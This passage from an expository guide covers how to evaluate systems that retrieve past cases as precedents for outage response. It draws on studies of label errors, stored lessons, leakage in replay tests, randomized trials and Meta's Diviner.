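Labeling records as outdated is safer than deleting them only if the labels are reliable. When about 40% of the labels were wrong, one model that saw every statement with its label scored 11.8 points lower than it did without labels, because the wrong labels steered it to the wrong statement. A court's link from a ruling to the opinion that replaced it is a reliable label, but an automatic guess about which outage reports are outdated may not be worth showing to a model.

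Vinayaka proposes testing the deletion rule before using it. Vinayaka compared deletion with no deletion on half of the 204 questions at each level of label errors, then applied the better policy to the other half. This gave 65.5% accuracy across all levels, against 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. The statements came from templates, so the error rate at which deletion starts to reduce accuracy will differ in other systems. A company can easily run the same test on old outages whose right response it knows.

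### Storing cases or storing lessons

Many systems also store general lessons that a language model draws from cases, such as "when one site rejects requests, undo the latest change". Lessons are short and easy to apply. But a model that follows a wrong lesson produces new cases shaped by the lesson, and another model may draw the same lesson from them. Deleting the lesson doesn't remove those cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*.

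They tested it with three language models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Each system went through ten rounds of practice, storing something after every task, and then faced new tasks. On average over the nine combinations, the systems succeeded at these rates:

| What the system kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
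| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with lessons written afresh for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, all four did better on average than a system with no memory, which succeeded on about 41% of tasks. But records with lessons added were less useful than records alone. The last system also learned when to write a lesson and when to use the records directly, so discarding lessons isn't the only reason for its lead. A separate comparison changed only whether the system stored its lessons afterwards. Discarding them raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% with one model on household chores, and by 3.3 to 12.3 percentage points in the other three combinations of model and task.

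The evidence that errors pass from old lessons into new ones is weaker. Lessons drawn from tasks that had used a suspect lesson were more often suspect, but a difficult group of tasks could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also found that good lessons help. On 30 everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps, a model succeeded 23% of the time with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. When a stronger model screened the lessons before storage, the success rate of a system that kept only lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks. Adding the screened lessons to the system that discarded its own lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

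DiDi's system already takes roughly the approach this favours, since it writes a new note for each dispute from four past orders. An organisation that wants to keep lessons for the long term can put them in its written policy, where people review them before they take effect.

### Keeping the evidence with the case

A check usually ends in a yes or no, and the system then treats every accepted case alike. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores the details of the check with the case. When a software or web-browsing system finishes a task, a language model scores the result from 1 to 5 on whether it completed the task, fits the evidence, ran properly and would apply elsewhere. The model uses only information the system could access, such as error messages and the results of public tests. The scores are combined into a single number between 0 and 1 and a measure of confidence. If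 confidence is low, the model examines the task again, focusing on the evidence and the risks.

A case enters ordinary retrieval only if its score is at least 0.70 and its confidence at least 0.60. The system holds uncertain cases outside ordinary retrieval, much like the cases in surprise memory, and stores failures in a separate collection that it shows as warnings. The score, confidence and date of the check affect how high a case ranks in later searches, which case prevails when two conflict, and when the system archives a case.

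The method had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four language models and four sets of tasks. It beat the best earlier memory method by up to 7.9 points on web tasks and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on software and command-line tasks. A version that ran the same check once and discarded the score did worse in every combination. In these software and web tasks, error messages and test results give the checker a lot of evidence. A wrong refund decision produces no error message, so a claims team would need appeals or human-reviewed samples instead. Anyone who can add cases can also deliberately steer the model, so a company should control access to the case base as strictly as access to the policy itself.

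The company in the running example should also record who or what made each decision and which precedents they were shown. Suppose a model copied a wrong response from one past case to 30 later outages. A search may then return five cases that agree only because they repeat the same mistake, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. If the precedents are recorded, the system can count those cases as one. An engineer who finds the original mistake can also find and correct the 30 decisions that copied it.

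## Measuring whether precedents improve decisions

Suppose that engineers working without precedents choose the wrong first response in 20% of outages. The company then switches on its search. In 70% of outages the precedent fits, and the error rate there falls to 10%. In the other 30% it doesn't fit but looks plausible, and the error rate rises to 50%. Overall, engineers are now wrong in

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%

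of outages, which is worse than having no system. If the system showed nothing in the 30% where its precedent doesn't fit, engineers would return to their usual 20% there, and the overall rate would be

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

The search finds a fitting case equally often in both versions, so measuring the search alone gives both the same score. Improving the search until 75% of precedents fit would only bring the error rate back to 20%.

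### Scores that miss the decision

*Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) tested whether better evidence improves a language model's answers. The researchers graded passages by whether the text helped to answer the question, not just by topic, and removed those that didn't help. Human annotators confirmed that this filter tended to keep the useful evidence. Two other language models judged the resulting answers, and filtering improved them according to one model but made essentially no difference according to the other. Retrieval scores based on the same grades did not reliably predict answer quality on new topics.

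A poor retrieval score also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that answer quality hardly changed when the search missed 60% of the true nearest neighbours. Quality was measured partly by similarity to the answer from a perfect search, and that answer may itself have been wrong. But the result is plausible where good precedents are plentiful.

Scoring the final advice by its wording is also unreliable. In *CloudIR-Bench*, language models wrote root causes for public cloud outages that scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the engineers' account. Researchers read 375 of these causes and found only 99 (26%) correct. One answer attributed a failed file upload to "the backend service, API, or database", when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. It scored well because it described the symptom in similar words to the engineers' account.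 Giving GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents raised its similarity scores by between almost zero and about one point for causes, and by two to three points for remedies. Because wrong answers can also score well, such small gains are weak evidence that the past incidents helped.

### Replaying old cases in date order

For each outage, the leave-one-out test searches all the others, including later ones. That is a reasonable way to study the records, but it overstates what the system could have done at the time. For a realistic test, the developers should go through the old outages in date order and, for each one, search only the cases that engineers had closed by then. They should use earlier outages to choose settings such as the similarity cut-off, then keep those settings fixed for later ones.

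Ignoring dates can have a large effect. *SplitLight* (2026), a tool for checking recommender-system data, found that a leave-one-out test on one shopping dataset exposed 89% of the test items to information from the future. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that ranks lines of code by how soon programmers will remove them. It scored 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file and 0.72 when they tested it forward in time. Guessing scores 0.5, so a third of the model's apparent advantage over guessing came from the split. Programmers often add many lines in one change, and those lines tend to survive or be removed together, but splitting by file put some of them in the training data and others in the test.

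A date split doesn't solve this completely. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that 95% of disk drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides of a date cut. Whether this overlap matters depends on how people will use the system. For example, the payment service will fail again, so its earlier outages belong in the search, but a second report of the same outage does not.

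A forward test also searches very few cases for early outages, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) handles this with a second test that uses equally small samples in random order. For the 300th outage, the company could search 299 others picked at random from all years and compare the result with a search of the 299 that came before it.

The query must also contain only what people knew at the time, or hindsight leakage will make the test too easy. This is harder for a system that runs its own checks, because the measurements it would have read may no longer be available. For Diviner, Meta's incident-diagnosis system, Ghosh and colleagues replay each incident with the original alert, the saved results of each check, and the versions of the model and case base from that time. The replay cannot reproduce slow queries or missing permissions,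 so they use it to compare versions of the system. It also cannot show what would have happened if the engineer had acted differently, only whether the advice names a response that reviewers later judged right.

### No precedent, a random one, or the retrieved one

The company should run each replay three times: once without a precedent, once with a past outage picked at random, and once with the outage the search retrieved. The difference in results between the last two runs shows what the search contributes. Without the random version, the company could credit the search with an improvement that any example would have produced.

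Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, ran this comparison on cancer patients leaving a Boston hospital. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and predicted whether the patient would die within 90 days. The patient died within that time in 16% of the 5,666 test records. In some versions, the model first read the summaries and outcomes of five other patients. The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

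| What the model received | Ranking score | Correct predictions | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only, original wording of the question | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Summary only, same wording as with examples | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients as well | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients as well | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

Including similar patients produced many more correct predictions than the original wording, but including random patients worked just as well, and predicting that everyone survives would have been right 83.6% of the time. The model had been predicting death far too often, and the examples, most of whom had lived, made it do so less. It also became worse at telling which patients were in danger. The outcomes of the five similar patients were less informative than the patient's own summary, and the model relied less on the summary because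 it gave weight to those outcomes.

With a better embedding model, similar patients beat random ones by 0.021 on the ranking score, a real but small benefit, though giving no examples at all still worked better. The summaries were unusually informative and all came from one hospital. The earlier study that Zhan and colleagues set out to check found that similar patients raised a larger model's ranking score from 0.742 to 0.813 for one type of brain tumour, but it had no random-patient control. Precedents probably help more when the new case comes with little information, as an alert usually does.

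The first two rows of the table also show that rewording the question changed the ranking score more than choosing similar rather than random patients did, so all three versions of a replay need the same wording.

### Rare and severe cases

An average can improve while the worst outages go worse. Suppose a replay of 500 outages includes 20 severe ones:

| | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
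| Wrong responses in 480 ordinary outages | 98 | 59 |
| Wrong responses in 20 severe outages | 2 | 6 |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 13% |
| Cost, at 1 hour per ordinary mistake and 20 per severe one | 138 hours | 179 hours |

With only 20 severe outages, the rise from two mistakes to six could be due to chance, and no calculation can determine whether it is. Someone should review all six cases to find out whether the precedent caused the mistake.

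Developers should also report results by kind of outage. Diviner identified the exact cause in 55% of incidents involving infrastructure, hardware or networks, but in only 25% of those caused by experiments that teams were rolling out. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor results in some categories largely to missing data, such as a record of which users were in which experiment, and adding more precedents would not supply that data.

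### Running silently

Next, the company can run a silent trial, recording the system's advice on live alerts without showing it to anyone. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model used a heart patient's first day of records to predict whether the child would stay more than three days. It was right 88% of the time in tests and about 77% of the time on 1,052 live admissions. Part of the fall may come from a change in the patients. Long stays made up 73% of the test group but about 61% of the live admissions, judging by the published error rates, so predicting a long stay for everyone would also have been less accurate in the trial. The paper also cites a silent trial of a model for detecting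 kidney obstruction in infants, whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

The hospital also tried showing clinicians similar past patients. In a 25-case pilot, intensive-care clinicians rated the usefulness of these patients at 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. These ratings don't show whether anyone decided differently. The researchers argue that a middling score is desirable, because a very high one would mean that the cases only confirmed what clinicians knew, but the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any mediocre result. The search also looks weak, because the most similar patient had the same category of stay, short or long, 48% of the time, while two random patients from the test group would match about 60% of the time.

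A silent run is a good time to check how often the system has a close case, which fields are missing from live alerts, and how quickly the advice arrives. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart drugs, recommends similar checks before a model influences care. Speed matters because advice is useless once the service has recovered. Diviner took a median of 7 minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and about 15 to reach a conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced engineer may be faster on a familiar fault.

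### A controlled trial

A silent run cannot show how people react to precedents. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge decision support the way they judge treatments, by patient outcomes. For the company, this means randomly choosing whether the engineer gets precedents for each alert, then comparing wrong first responses and recovery times with and without precedents.

The trial needs more outages than many companies have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 13%, it needs about 440 outages in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 22%, it needs about 6,500. A small harm could therefore go unnoticed for years, which is a good reason to do the easier tests first.

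The company can reduce these numbers by running the search in both groups, recording what it would have shown, and comparing only the outages where a precedent would have appeared. If those outages are 70% of the total and their error rate falls from 20% to 10%, about 280 outages per group are enough. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a planned test of this kind for a system that reminds an AI coding assistant of earlier decisions. For 14 days the reminders are off, but the system logs each one it would have given. The plan also fixes in advance which results will count for the reminders, against them, or neither way. One weakness is that the test compares two successive fortnights, and the work may differ between them.

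An engineer who learns something from a precedent will also use it on later cases where the system shows her nothing, which shrinks the measured benefit. Assigning whole teams to work with or without precedents avoids this, but few companies have enough teams for a reliable comparison.

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better-designed experiments on showing similar cases to decision-makers. Thirty-six radiologists each diagnosed eight MRI scans, four with a search for similar past scans and four without. Half used the search first and half used it last, so practice could not explain the result. The test scans were all more recent than those in the database, and a specialist marked the diagnoses without knowing how the radiologists had reached them. Accuracy rose from 63%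 (91 of 144 readings) without the search to 74% (106 of 144) with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant, and reading time barely changed.

Their headline figures are larger, at 56% correct for readings that used only ordinary reference sources and 71% for those that used only the search. These figures are less reliable because, as in the lung studies, the radiologists chose when to look something up. Comparing readings by whether the search was available keeps the groups that the researchers assigned.

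Accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 scans, stayed the same for 18 and fell for 9. For three scans, two of three radiologists were right without the search and none of three were right with it. Chance could account for some of these drops. If the search has no effect and each radiologist has a one-in-three chance of getting a scan right, two will be right without the search and none with it on about 7% of scans. These three scans are still worth studying, because the search may have led the radiologists to the wrong diagnosis. The test included only conditions in the database, so it could not measure the harm from precedents when a condition is missing from the database.

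Measuring that kind of harm directly requires including wrong advice on purpose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions, and the invitations did not mention that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions. A company can include misleading precedents in training drills, where they can't prolong a real outage.

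### Meta's Diviner

The October 2026 paper on Diviner gives the fullest recent account of precedents in daily operations. The system has supported several thousand incidents in the infrastructure that ranks and recommends content at Meta. It reduces each reviewed incident to a *failure signature*, a short summary of the circumstances, symptoms, cause, remedy and the evidence that separated this cause from others. It embeds the first four separately, so a new alert can match an old incident on symptoms even if the causes differ, and a long report cannot dominate the search. The system then filters or re-ranks the matches by recorded facts, such as the service affected, and shows which facts they share.

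Diviner treats a retrieved incident as a hypothesis to check. If the old incident was attributed to a recent release, Diviner checks whether a release went out this time and whether the errors began after it. It also distinguishes a check that found nothing from one that failed to run. If a query for recent releases times out, the engineer still doesn't know whether a release went out.

Ghosh and colleagues reuse the tests from past cases but not the conclusions, because a conclusion such as "a faulty release did it" helps only if the same cause recurs. For the sudden rejections of requests described earlier, experts wrote down how to check the upstream services, the traffic, recent changes and the form of the requests. Each check can confirm or rule out a possible cause, even when the actual cause differs from last time. After several rounds of review, Diviner traced later incidents of this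 kind to their upstream source within minutes.

Meta scored Diviner only on incidents with a reliable reviewed cause. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of them and pointed towards the right subsystem or mechanism in 60%. A language model did the scoring, and experts checked a sample. These rates may not hold for incidents whose causes are less clear.

In teams whose experts had written checks for the system, incidents that used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Estimated engineering effort fell by about 15%. In groups without such checks, time to mitigation fell by only 0% to 10%, which suggests that the experts' knowledge matters a lot.

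This comparison is observational, because nobody assigned incidents to Diviner at random. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the assisted incidents may have differed in type, staffing or quality of monitoring. Typical mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold between and within kinds of cause, so a group with more quick incidents would have much shorter times even if Diviner had no effect.

The figure also covers the whole system, including its automatic checks and its rules for evidence, so it doesn't separate out the effect of retrieving past incidents. In a controlled replay with the same underlying model, Diviner scored 11 points higher than a general-purpose agent on identifying the exact cause (interval 3 to 20), but the two differed in all of these components. The comparison of RCACopilot with plain GPT-4 also mixed the effect of past incidents with that of extra diagnostic data.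 Meta could isolate the effect of retrieval by replaying the same incidents with the search switched off, and again with random past incidents in place of the retrieved ones.

### What to log and watch

Once the system is in use, the company should record every precedent it showed, whether the engineer followed or overruled it, and whether it later proved wrong. These invented figures cover 200 outages in one quarter:

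| | Precedent was right | Precedent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer followed it | 130 | 20 |
| Engineer overruled it | 10 | 40 |

Engineers followed a third of the wrong precedents and rejected 7% of the right ones. If they follow 190 of 200 precedents next quarter and 140 are still right, they must have followed at least 50 of the 60 wrong ones, which means they have largely stopped checking. A company that tracked only how often engineers accepted the precedents would see this as an improvement.

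Reviewers should fill in the columns for a random sample of outages, including those that ended well, because people mostly report mistakes that caused trouble. A wrong precedent that only wasted ten minutes would otherwise go unrecorded. The verdict on an overruled precedent is partly a guess, since nobody tried the response it suggested.

How often people consult the system is a weaker signal. When the two residents in the study by Böttcher and colleagues could choose whether to use the image search, they used it in 18 of 28 readings at first and 15 of 28 later. That drop could mean they had learned the material, lost patience with the tool, or met easier scans, so it helps to ask for a one-word reason when someone dismisses a precedent.

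The company should also be careful about crediting its corrections for later improvements. Diviner's diagnostic procedures scored 20% to 40% higher after reviewers updated them, but a procedure that reviewers pick because it has just done badly will often do better next time anyway. Ghosh and colleagues say that a firm claim needs a test on later incidents not used in the update. The same applies when the company corrects a group of cases after a bad month.

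There is little published guidance on this stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them. One inexpensive safeguard is to keep withholding precedents from a small random share of low-risk outages, perhaps one in twenty, after the trial ends. The comparison will be slow and rough, but the company needs it to know whether engineers would now do better without precedents.
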